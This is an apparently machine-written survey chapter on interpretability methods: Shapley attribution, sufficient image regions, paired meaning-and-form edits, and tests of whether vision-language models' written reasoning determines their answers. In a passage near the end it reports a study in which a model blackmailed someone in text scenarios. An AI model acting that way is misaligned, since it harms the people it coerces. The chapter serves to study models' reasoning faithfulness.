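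A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a cue's effect over every order in which the cues could appear. The coats raise the score by 0.7 if they appear first and add nothing if they appear after the snow, so their Shapley value is 0.35. The snow adds 0.8 if it appears first and 0.1 if it appears after the coats, so its value is 0.45. The coats therefore get a large share of the credit for an answer they did not affect. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with simple rule-based models of product reviews.

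They also show how masking can create a sufficient fragment. One of their rules scores how a beer tastes by finding the opinion word closest to "taste". In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the rule uses the first "amazing", since the second describes the smell. If masking leaves only "Tastes" and the second "amazing", the second "amazing" becomes the closest opinion word and produces the same score. The two words are therefore sufficient, even though the rule didn't use the second "amazing" on the full review.

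Photographs often contain more than one fragment that is enough for a classifier's answer. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch, so a search that stops at the first set would miss the others.

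### Fragments in vision-language models

Feng, Carter and their colleagues studied small networks trained for one task. Later studies of vision-language models also find that a small part of the image can be enough, but people would often choose the same part. *LLMind* (2026) tested two models with 2 billion parameters on questions about a specified region of a photograph. The models did better with 3% of the pixels, chosen to show mainly that region, than with the whole photograph. They scored below 60% with the whole photograph, so the method may help such weak models more than strong ones.

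Context can also be enough for an answer when the part of the picture that the question is about is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from each of 118 pictures and tested ten vision-language models. The models often reported the missing part as visible, so that part was not necessary for their answer.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, search for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Their method, EAGLE, divides an image into 64 regions and gives a set of regions S this score for a one-word answer:

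score(S) = P(answer | only S visible) + [1 − P(answer | S hidden)]

It then builds a ranking by repeatedly adding the region that raises the score most, which takes 2,080 runs of the model. The researchers check each ranking with two tests. The insertion test reveals the regions in ranked order, and the deletion test hides them in that order. Each test reports the answer's average probability along the way. A good ranking scores high on insertion, because the probability rises quickly, and low on deletion, because it falls quickly.

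For captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ranking image regions by sufficiency alone scored 0.698 on insertion and 0.525 on deletion, while ranking them by necessity alone scored 0.618 and 0.461. The two criteria therefore rank regions differently in current models too. Using both scored 0.701 and 0.460, slightly better than sufficiency alone on insertion and necessity alone on deletion.

The same search can find regions that cause a mistake. InternVL3.5-4B, another open model, failed to recognise a spoon partly behind a fork. When Chen and colleagues removed the head of the fork, the model identified the spoon. Comparing the full image with no image would not have revealed this, because some regions made the right answer more likely and others made it less likely.

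### Ranking image and text together

Words in the prompt can also be evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks image tokens and prompt tokens in one list. By its criterion, a ranking is faithful if removing the highest-ranked tokens makes the probability of the model's response fall fastest.

Testing every token separately would take too many runs, so their method, VTRACE, estimates the ranking from attention weights and the vectors that attention passes on. It adds up the contributions along every path from an input token to the response, including paths through the written reasoning. It then uses removal to set the balance between image and text. Let D_I be the fall in the log probability of the response when the image tokens are masked, D_T the fall when the prompt's text tokens are masked, and D_IT the fall when both are. The image's contribution is its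 Shapley value:

image contribution = ½ [D_I + (D_IT − D_T)]

This averages the effect of removing the image first and the effect of removing it after the text, so it splits any interaction between the image and the text equally between the two.

Yuan and colleagues find that earlier methods rank image evidence too low. When Qwen3-VL-8B correctly counted two dogs, two earlier methods put no image tokens among the ten most important. Much of their ranking was option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE put seven image tokens in its top ten.

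In another example, an officer's cap was important evidence, but its token ranked 164th of 176 image tokens when the method counted only direct contributions to the answer. It rose to 51st when the method followed the strongest path through the written reasoning, and to 2nd when it followed every path. The cap had influenced many words of the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

To test the rankings, the researchers removed tokens in 20 steps and then restored them in the same order. They blurred image regions instead of blacking them out. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) had compared blurred, blank and noisy replacements and found that blurring gave the best balance in such tests because it disturbs the image least. The table shows results averaged over six benchmarks, with the probability of the response rescaled from 0 to 1.

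| Ranking method | Recovery (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without balancing image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |
| Without paths through other tokens | 0.470 | 0.273 |

VTRACE beat all seven earlier methods. Balancing image and text accounts for only a small part of its performance, while tracing indirect paths accounts for much more. Earlier methods therefore ranked the image low partly because they didn't trace its influence through the reasoning.

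Because of the rescaling, these scores measure how well a method orders the tokens, not how much the model's response depended on the image. A method could score well by correctly ordering tiny effects, even if removing the whole image barely changed the probability of the response.

The tests also keep the original response fixed, including its written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions an officer's cap, the model can predict many of the later words from that text after the cap is removed from the image. The probability of the response may then stay high, even if the model would have written something quite different without the cap.

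## Separating core meaning from surface form in text

Deleting words shows which ones a model's answer depends on, but it usually changes both the meaning and the form of the text. To test the effect of form alone, researchers reword a question so that the right answer stays the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with 677 school maths problems, changing only the characters' names or the way a number is written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". If a model solves the original but fails the new version, its answer depends on form.

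A model that changes its answers when a text is reworded may still respond to meaning. Suppose two models each change 20% of their answers after a rewording, so rewording alone can't tell them apart. When an edit changes the meaning so that the original answer is no longer right, the first model changes 90% of its answers and the second still changes only 20%. The first is somewhat sensitive to wording but much more sensitive to meaning, while the second is no more sensitive to meaning than to wording.

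Stable answers can be misleading too. The OLMo-2 models that Shaib and colleagues tested kept their original answers about as often when key words were replaced with opposites as when they were replaced with synonyms. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, solved all 213 standard problems in each of five attempts. The model also gave an ordinary solution to 29% of the problems that made no sense.

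### Pairing an edit to meaning with an edit to form

*Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measures how models respond to a question's core meaning, such as the numbers and the operation in a multiplication, and to its surface form. In its causal graph, the question affects the answer through both meaning and form. The paper treats the path through meaning as the direct effect and form as the mediator, so a large direct effect is desirable in this graph.

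Let d and s be the original meaning and form, and d′ and s′ the edited ones. The exact direct effect is then:

Y(d′, s′) − Y(d, s′)

This is a total direct effect, as noted in the paper's appendix. The second term is a problem because it requires a text with the edited form but the original meaning. If the original question is "What is 50 times 20?" and the edit hides the 50, that text would have to read "What is BLANK times 20?" and still mean "What is 50 times 20?" An experimenter can create such a mixed state inside a network by inserting a stored value, but not in a sentence, because its words determine both its form and its meaning.

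Han and colleagues therefore use a text that keeps the original meaning and changes the form in a similar way. In this example, BLANK stands for a marker that hides one word:

| Version | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is 50 times 20? | 1000 |
| Meaning and form edited | What is BLANK times 20? | none |
| Form edited | What BLANK 50 times 20? | 1000 |

For the edit to form, they hide the nearest word that is neither a number nor the operation, which here is "is". They make both edits to every question that the model originally answered correctly, and count how many answers change:

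- The approximated direct causal effect (ADCE), the score for meaning, is the share of answers that change after the edit to meaning and form, minus the share that change after the edit to form alone.
- The approximated indirect causal effect (AICE), the score for form, is the share that change after the edit to form alone.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly. Hiding a number changes 90 of the answers, and hiding a neighbouring word changes 15. The score for form is 0.15, which is a noise floor like the one from the same-label swap in the X-ray audit. Subtracting it from 0.90 gives a score for meaning of 0.75.

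Han and colleagues also prove that the score for meaning combines sufficiency and necessity. The proof assumes that any answer that changes after the edit to form also changes after the edit to meaning. In the example, the 15 answers that changed after the edit to form are then among the 90 that changed after the edit to meaning, and the other 75 change only when the meaning does. Intact meaning would have been sufficient to preserve those 75, which are 83% of the 90 answers that changed after the edit to meaning. It was also necessary for the same 75, which are 88% of the 85 answers that stayed the same after the edit to form, because they changed when the meaning did. Since every question gets both edits, researchers can check the assumption by looking for answers that changed only after the edit to form.

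### Results for twelve models

Han and colleagues tested twelve models on five tasks: two-digit multiplication, school maths problems from GSM8K, unscrambling words, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and everyday multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. They hid words in the first three tasks. The other two have no obvious key words, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the questions instead.

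Most models had a positive score for meaning on most tasks. The closed models, from the GPT and Claude families, depended more on meaning than on form. The open models, such as Llama-2, were more sensitive to form, but less so as they got larger. A version of Llama-3-70B with random weights scored 0. We can learn little about the measure from this result because the network answered no questions correctly, so there were no answers to test.

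The score for meaning also rose with accuracy. Han and colleagues fitted a straight line for each task, which explained between 78% and 98% of the variation between models. On CommonsenseQA, where the fit was closest, the line predicts a score of 0.77 for a model with 80% accuracy. The score therefore ranks models on ordinary benchmarks much as accuracy does, and it is most useful where the two differ.

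Llama-3-8B scored −0.071 for meaning on the sentence task. Its accuracy was 45.7%, where guessing gives 50%, so many of its correct answers were probably luck and didn't depend on meaning. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 0.455 and accuracy to 77.1%. Training on the task instead raised them to 0.318 and 74.3%. The researchers suggest that training activated knowledge the model already had. The improvement from worked examples is better evidence for this, because the examples left the model's weights unchanged, while the training data included the same kinds of edits as the test. Both results are based on only 70 original questions.

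The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, so the differences between them are weak evidence about current systems. Later studies have used similar paired edits, but apparently not this score.

### Planting a misleading cue

To test whether the score detects a known shortcut, Han and colleagues trained two Llama-3 models to recognise toxic online comments. In one group of comments, toxicity went together with a mention of someone's identity, such as a religion. In the second, the association was reversed. Each training set had 4,526 comments, of which the first group made up 50%, 70%, 90% or 100%.

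As that share grew, accuracy on new comments that fitted the association stayed high, but the score for meaning fell. For example, if an edit turns an abusive comment about a religion into a polite one, a model that relies on the mention of religion still answers "toxic", which lowers its score for meaning.

On comments that broke the association, accuracy and the score followed the same trend. A researcher who already knew about the cue could therefore have tested for it with accuracy alone. Paired edits have an advantage when nobody knows the cue, because their writer only needs to know what makes a comment toxic.

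### Numbers and wording in arithmetic problems

Arithmetic makes it easier to control an edit, since a formula fixes the right answer. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, divide a word problem into its numbers, its operation and its wording, and use four kinds of edit:

| What changes | Original problem | Edited problem | Right answers |
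|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and result | 87 candies shared among 29 friends | 35 candies shared among 5 friends | 3, then 7 |
| Numbers only | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 both times |
| Wording, operation and result | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17, then 29 |
| Wording only | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends pay 6 tickets each for a ride | 102 both times |

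The mediator in this study is the correct result. The total effect of the numbers is how often the model's answer changes when new numbers can change the result. Their direct effect is how often the answer changes when new numbers leave the result the same. A perfect model would have a direct effect of zero, so the direct effect in this graph measures error, whereas in Han and colleagues' graph it is the desired response.

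The researchers tested thirteen models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3. Each problem ended in an unfinished sentence such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so the model had to give the result without showing its working. When the researchers removed this sentence as a check, the total and direct effects became about equal. The difference between the two effects therefore depended on what the problem asked.

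Outside the GPT-3 family, even the larger models changed their answers almost as often after edits that preserved the correct result as after edits that changed it. GPT-3 Davinci-003 did much better on problems with two numbers, where edits that preserved the result changed its answer 17% of the time. With three numbers, this rose to 87%. Some of these changes must be miscalculations rather than shortcuts, since a model can get 13 × 10 and 65 × 2 wrong in different ways.

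How the effect was measured also mattered. In GPT-NeoX-20B, edits that changed the result affected the relative probability of the right answers about 1,000 times as much as edits that preserved it. Yet the model's answers changed about equally often in both cases. The model responded to the result, but usually not enough to change the number it gave.

Stolfo and colleagues also compared the open model LLaMA 7B with Alpaca, the same model after training on general instructions. Alpaca changed its answers less often, both when an edit left the correct result the same and when it altered the result. The gap between the two rates rose only from 9.0% to 9.5%. The training had mostly made the answers harder to change, but in a test with only result-preserving edits, it would have appeared to make the model more robust.

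### Adding irrelevant passages

Researchers can also leave the problem's wording alone and add text that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added such passages to 60 graduate economics problems. The passages have a median length of 37 words, compared with 226 for the problems. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one, and another language model graded the answers.

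| Models | Original | With passage | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason first, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Accuracy fell by 12.3 points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning does not protect models from this drop, because the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. The groups differ more in relative terms, with models that reason by default losing 17% of their correct answers and those with no reasoning mode losing 31%.

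When the models had to explain their answers, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. The passage seems to have led the models into a different derivation, and they then gave the answer it implied.

Akimitsu presents the benchmark as a way to separate recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer. The fall in accuracy alone can't separate the two, because a student who understands economics can also be misled by a plausible but irrelevant detail. The experiment also had no edit that changed the right answer, and the models still solved about 46% of the problems that included the passage.

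Two versions of a problem also cannot separate the effect of misleading content from that of extra length. *DAGGER* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing several kinds of irrelevant sentence in Bangla maths problems. Quantities belonging to other people or things in the story were the most disruptive, with error rates of 46% to 94% across models. Sentences about a different attribute led to error rates of 24% to 81%. The content therefore probably matters, though the ranges overlap. The amount of irrelevant text also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one irrelevant addition to 19% with fifteen.

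A fall in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. *perturber* (2026) tested harmless edits on multiple-choice science questions. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers in each model, but accuracy stayed almost the same because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### Edits that preserve the answer but not the meaning

Han and colleagues assume that a question's meaning and form are independent, but several of their edits to form also change the meaning. One edit turned "What do people aim to do at work?" into a question about overtime hours, with "complete job" still the right answer. Another turned "Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog" into "Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car", where the second sentence still does not follow from the first. If a model gets the new version wrong, it may have failed at a new question, but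 the method counts this as sensitivity to form.

Many researchers accept this looser standard. *Brittlebench* (2026), for example, treats an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. This definition works well for testing robustness, since a reliable model should answer both versions correctly, but it is a weak basis for calling one score "meaning" and the other "form".

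Han and colleagues checked their scores in a simulation with known true effects, and the scores followed the right trends. But the simulation represented meaning and form as two separate numbers, so it could not test whether anyone can separate them in a sentence. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) tried to separate them by their effects on a network's internal values. Rewrites that preserved the meaning sometimes shifted those values more than edits that changed it, and the paper concludes that the comparison does not isolate meaning.

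### When one edit is more disruptive than the other

The subtraction also assumes that the two edits disturb the form equally. Hiding "50" in "What is 50 times 20?" makes the question unanswerable, while hiding "is" does not. A model that had only memorised a table of products would lose its answer when "50" was hidden but might well keep it when "is" was hidden. It would then score high for meaning without doing any multiplication.

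The edit to meaning can be so disruptive that the score for meaning depends only on the edit to form. Han and colleagues added random typos to the multiplication questions and tested Llama-3-8B. The last column is the sum of the two scores, which equals the share of answers that changed after the edit to meaning.

| Chance of a typo per word | Accuracy | Score for meaning | Score for form | Sum |
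|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0% | 0.733 | 0.264 | 0.997 |
| 20% | 49.7% | 0.681 | 0.319 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 20.1% | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.998 |
| 70% | 9.3% | 0.438 | 0.556 | 0.994 |
| 90% | 3.1% | 0.444 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The edit to meaning changed nearly every answer at every level of typo noise. The score for meaning fell only because the edit to form changed more answers as noise increased. The table therefore shows a model that became easier to disrupt, whereas the researchers suggest that typos forced it to rely more on form and less on meaning. The paper reports exactly the same figures for a separate experiment with wrong labels, so they can't support its claim that the scores are robust to such labels.

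A stricter test replaces a key detail instead of hiding it and checks for the new right answer. If "50" becomes "10", the model must answer 200, whereas Han and colleagues would count any answer other than 1000 as a response to meaning. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies this test to language models that search for evidence. The answer and the passage it cites must both match the new statement after an edit to a value, a relation or the statement's scope, and the answer must stay the same after a paraphrase or an irrelevant insertion.

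### Language models as editors and judges

Han and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite questions and to check each rewrite by answering it. They kept an edit to form if Claude's answer stayed the same, and an edit to meaning if the answer changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the twelve models tested, so it had an advantage over the others on those two tasks because its own answers had helped to select the questions.

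Using separate judges helps but does not catch every fault. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed edits that added or removed a negation in product reviews without changing the opinion, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models judged the edits, and 58% passed both. Of these, language-model readers still rated 12% to 22% as broken or as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact. Agreement between the two judges was also only poor to moderate.

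People have rated edits somewhat higher in other studies. In *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the right label, though a label can stay correct even when the meaning changes. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model inserted errors into the logic of research papers, and annotators judged 88% of the edits correct.

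Error rates like these limit even a perfect model's score. Suppose that 12 of 100 edits to meaning fail to change the right answer, and 10 of 100 edits to form change it by accident. A model that always answers correctly would change 88 answers after the edits to meaning and 10 after the edits to form. It would score 0.78 for meaning instead of 1, and 0.10 for form instead of 0. Small differences between models may therefore come from errors in the edits.

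*RATE* (2024) reduces the error from unintended changes in rewriting by rewriting each text twice. To measure how sentiment affects a reward model, a language model might turn a positive review into a negative one and then turn that back into a positive one. *RATE* compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If the language model always tidies the grammar, it does so in both rewrites, so the effect cancels out. A side effect that appears only when the language model makes a review negative would remain.

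## Testing whether written reasoning determines the answer

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also edit this text to test whether the answer depends on it. Asked whether the bananas in a photograph are ripe, a model might write "The bananas in the picture are green" and then answer "no". The researcher changes "green" to "yellow", leaves the photograph alone and checks whether the answer becomes "yes".

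In a causal graph, the written reasoning is a mediator between the image and the answer. The image also keeps a direct path to the answer, because its tokens are still in the sequence when the model computes the answer. If v is the image, r the original reasoning and r′ the edited version, the test measures:

Y(v, r′) − Y(v, r)

### Early tests on text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the written reasoning of a language model with 175 billion parameters determined its answers. They cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with dots, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

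In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. They counted any change of answer, including this one. A stricter test would check for the exact value that the edit implies, as with the edited arithmetic questions.

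How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely by task. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The gain in accuracy from reasoning predicted this dependence poorly. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than on any other task except algebra.

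Larger models depended less on their reasoning in most of the tasks. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced internal values at the positions of the reasoning text and found that models trained for reasoning tended to depend on that text more than larger models without such training. In some cases, plausible reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

### Editing one clinical detail

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, applied the test to medical images and checked for the implied answer. Their procedure, CoT-Mediate, has five steps:

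1. The vision-language model receives an image and a question, writes its reasoning and answers.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and states the answer that the edited text implies.
3. The researchers keep the edit if it changes exactly one detail, contradicts the original and implies a different answer from the model's baseline answer.
4. They reinsert the edited reasoning and have the model answer again.
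5. They count the new answer as followed if it matches the implied answer, unmoved if it matches the baseline, and incoherent if it matches neither.

They reinsert the text in two ways. In the evidence condition, they put it in a new prompt after the word "Evidence" and instruct the model to base its answer only on that text. In the own-words condition, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be, and the model generates only the answer.

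The baseline is the model's answer after the researchers reinsert its original reasoning in the same way. They need this baseline because even unedited reasoning can change answers. Presenting the unedited reasoning as evidence changed 10.5% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 18.0% of MedGemma's, compared with showing the image alone.

Bhowal and colleagues ran both models on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, and based their main results on about 500 closed questions per model, most of them yes-or-no. They measured the noise floor with a paraphrase that changed no clinical detail.

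| | LLaVA-Med, evidence | LLaVA-Med, own words | MedGemma, evidence | MedGemma, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Unmoved | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Incoherent | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Changed after a paraphrase | 1.7% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

All four rates of following are far above the noise floor, so the clinical content of the edit clearly affected the answers. The paraphrase is important because yes-or-no questions have only one other answer to change to, so checking for the implied answer adds little. A coin flip would follow half of the edits on these questions, although Bhowal and colleagues write that it would fail their check. It would also change half of the answers after a paraphrase, which neither model did.

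GPT-4o-mini made each edit, identified the implied answer and judged whether its own edit was valid. No medical expert reviewed the results.

LLaVA-Med's "reasoning" was also very short, averaging 10.7 words compared with MedGemma's 29.5. One example, "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image", already states the answer if the question is whether the heart is enlarged. A model can follow an edit to that sentence by repeating the new conclusion. In the own-words condition, about 60% of the edits to LLaVA-Med's reasoning changed whether something was present or absent, and the model followed 86.0% of those edits.

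Edits to the stated side of the body had much less effect. In the own-words condition, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of them and MedGemma 47.4%, though these figures come from only 29 and 38 edits. The models may make little use of the side in their reasoning, or GPT-4o-mini may have been wrong about what some of these edits implied.

### Why the way of inserting the edit matters

With the same edits, LLaVA-Med appears to mostly follow its reasoning in the own-words condition and mostly ignore it in the evidence condition. Of the 460 questions that allow a paired comparison, it followed the edit only in the own-words condition on 190 and only in the evidence condition on 7. For MedGemma, the counts were 42 and 24 out of 364.

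A model can treat evidence in the prompt as someone else's claim and weigh it against the image. When text instead appears as the model's own reasoning, the model has apparently already committed to it, and language models learn to continue text consistently. Bhowal and colleagues therefore regard the own-words condition as the stronger causal test and the evidence result as a lower bound.

However, the two conditions differed in more than authorship. The evidence prompt told the model to use only the text, while the own-words prompt told it to reason only from the image. LLaVA-Med also had not followed the requested format when it wrote its original reasoning, so the forced version looked somewhat different from its own output.

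How to interpret an unchanged answer also depends on whether the model can write more before answering. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, changed steps in the reasoning of nine open language models and let them continue. The models usually recovered, even from false facts and faulty steps, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". If the answer stays the same in such a test, the model may have corrected the mistake in its later reasoning rather than ignored what it had written. In CoT-Mediate's own-words condition, the model can't make such a correction.

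Von Recum and colleagues also found that paraphrasing long reasoning lowered accuracy. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, which seem to help models notice mistakes. So a paraphrase that preserves every fact can still remove something the model uses, and a noise floor measured with paraphrases may be too high.

An edit can also have little effect because the model would never have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in text scenarios where a model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often the model did it. Sentences with the intended meaning, chosen from many possible next sentences the model generated, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text poorly, and the model's later text didn't take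 them into account or soon contradicted them.

However, models may not recognise such edits as tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detected changes to their reasoning with very modest accuracy.

### Deference that looks like reasoning

A model that follows edited text may be deferring to it, accepting a claim because someone supplied it. If the text says the heart is enlarged, a model that always agrees with supplied text and a model that relies on its own reasoning both answer "yes".

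Bhowal and colleagues measure one kind of deference by removing the instruction to rely only on the evidence:

deference effect = share changed with the instruction − share changed without it

Removing the instruction lowered MedGemma's rate of changed answers by 9.0 points, from 55.9% to 46.9%. It raised LLaVA-Med's by 1.7 points, from 36.3% to 38.0%, an increase that could be chance. The paper's abstract gives these effects with the signs reversed, as +9.0 for MedGemma and −1.7 for LLaVA-Med.

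So about a sixth of MedGemma's changed answers came from the instruction. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-Med's changes came entirely from the text's content, but the experiment can't show this, because a model that defers to supplied text by habit would also behave the same with and without the instruction.

They then kept the edited text identical, left out the instruction and varied only the stated source. The table shows how many answers changed.

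| Stated source | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence", no author given | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma was affected slightly more by text labelled as the senior radiologist's than by text labelled as the student's. LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between those two labels but was least affected by text labelled as its own. Bhowal and colleagues attribute all of LLaVA-Med's variation across labels to this last one, although naming the radiologist or the student also lowered the rate by 11 to 13 points compared with "Evidence".

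LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the inserted text 16.0% of the time when the prompt described the text as the model's own finding, and 73.5% of the time when the text replaced the model's reasoning. Telling a model that it wrote a text is therefore a poor substitute for replacing its reasoning with that text.

The researchers also replaced the image with a grey rectangle while presenting the edited text as evidence. The share of changed answers rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma. The image had apparently kept some answers from changing, even though the researchers had instructed the models to use only the text. But they did not test the grey rectangle with the original reasoning, so the rectangle alone may have changed some of these answers.

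Text can also affect a model's answer more than the visual evidence it gathers as it reasons. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that zoom in on parts of the picture and found that mistakes in the written steps affected accuracy much more than wrong image crops did.

### The link from the image to the reasoning

Suppose a model writes "The bananas are yellow" about every photograph of bananas and always bases its answer on that sentence. Its answer would change to match any edit to its reasoning, even though it never used the image. Such a model is plausible, since the models that Asadi and colleagues tested described images they had not been given.

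Let R(v) be the reasoning that the model writes for the real image, and R(v*) the reasoning it writes for a reference image. The image's indirect effect through the reasoning is:

Y(v, R(v)) − Y(v, R(v*))

If the model writes the same text for both images, this effect is zero, even if the answer depends strongly on the text. Editing the reasoning tests only whether the reasoning affects the answer. To show that the image determines the answer through the reasoning, a researcher must also test whether the image affects the reasoning.

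CoT-Mediate includes a step in which another model checks the reasoning against the image, but Bhowal and colleagues left it out of this run. The step matters because a model's answers may not depend on the image. In the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, a model called LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests part of the missing link. The researchers used an image editor to remove an object from pictures, which gave about 5,300 test items based on roughly 3,400 different pictures, and ran eight open models on both versions. They measured how far the answer probabilities moved:

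shift = ½ Σ |p(answer, original) − p(answer, edited)|

They then calculated the correlation between this shift and whether the model's reasoning for either picture mentioned the object. A high correlation means that models tend to mention the objects that affect their answers. The correlation averaged only 0.200 and 0.129 on the two sets of questions when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when they answered first and explained afterwards.

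An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, so this score measures only how well the explanation reflects what mattered to the answer. The noise floor was also high. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, removing an object changed 13.8% of its answers, but just having the editor reproduce the picture changed 8.0%.

The reasoning can also lead a model away from evidence in the image. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly after reasoning. They kept the reasoning fixed and replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. Compared with these replacements, the real image raised the probability of the correct option by 0.074 on average, and that of the model's wrong choice by only 0.015. The wrong option still had the highest probability because the reasoning favoured it.

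In 33.8% of the errors, the model already ranked the wrong option first halfway through its reasoning and continued to do so. Pan and colleagues then left the reasoning unchanged but shifted some attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while the model produced its answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. So a model can depend on its written reasoning and be less accurate as a result.

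### Testing both links together

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict version of the requirement for self-driving cars. The camera image should determine a description of the scene, the description should determine a reason, the reason a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre the car's path. If a researcher changes the written manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the path must turn right, and there must be no other route through which the image could restore the original path.

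They also train a model to check whether each step is consistent with the others, and prove that consistency is necessary under their definition but not sufficient. A driving model could compute its path directly from the image and write a consistent explanation that had no effect on the path. A researcher can look for this by editing the scene. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, removing the tree from the image should remove both the stated reason and the lane change.

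The strict version rules out any direct path from image to answer, which is more than most uses require. A direct path can be useful when the reasoning is wrong, as the errors that Pan and colleagues studied show. A weaker requirement is that both links hold for the same fact:

| Does the written fact change with the image? | Does the answer change with the written fact? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
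| Yes | Yes | The image can determine the answer through the reasoning |
| Yes | No | The description follows the image, but the answer comes from elsewhere |
| No | Yes | The answer depends on an invented or habitual description |
| No | No | This part of the reasoning has no role, though the image may still act directly |

Both tests must use the same questions, because if 60% of questions pass each test, as few as 20% may pass both. The tests must also concern the same detail, because a model could describe a fruit's colour correctly and then base its answer on an invented detail about the fruit's shape.

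Accuracy can't replace either test. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that models can answer correctly after reasoning that contradicts the image, and incorrectly after describing the image accurately.

### Where written reasoning helps

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, are older and lack built-in reasoning, and most tasks had only 200 questions.

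| Task | Average change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

Reasoning helped most when the model could put the relevant facts into words and work from the text. When given several images, for example, the models tended to describe each one and compare the descriptions. Reasoning often helped larger models on logic and algorithm puzzles, but smaller models often did worse with it.

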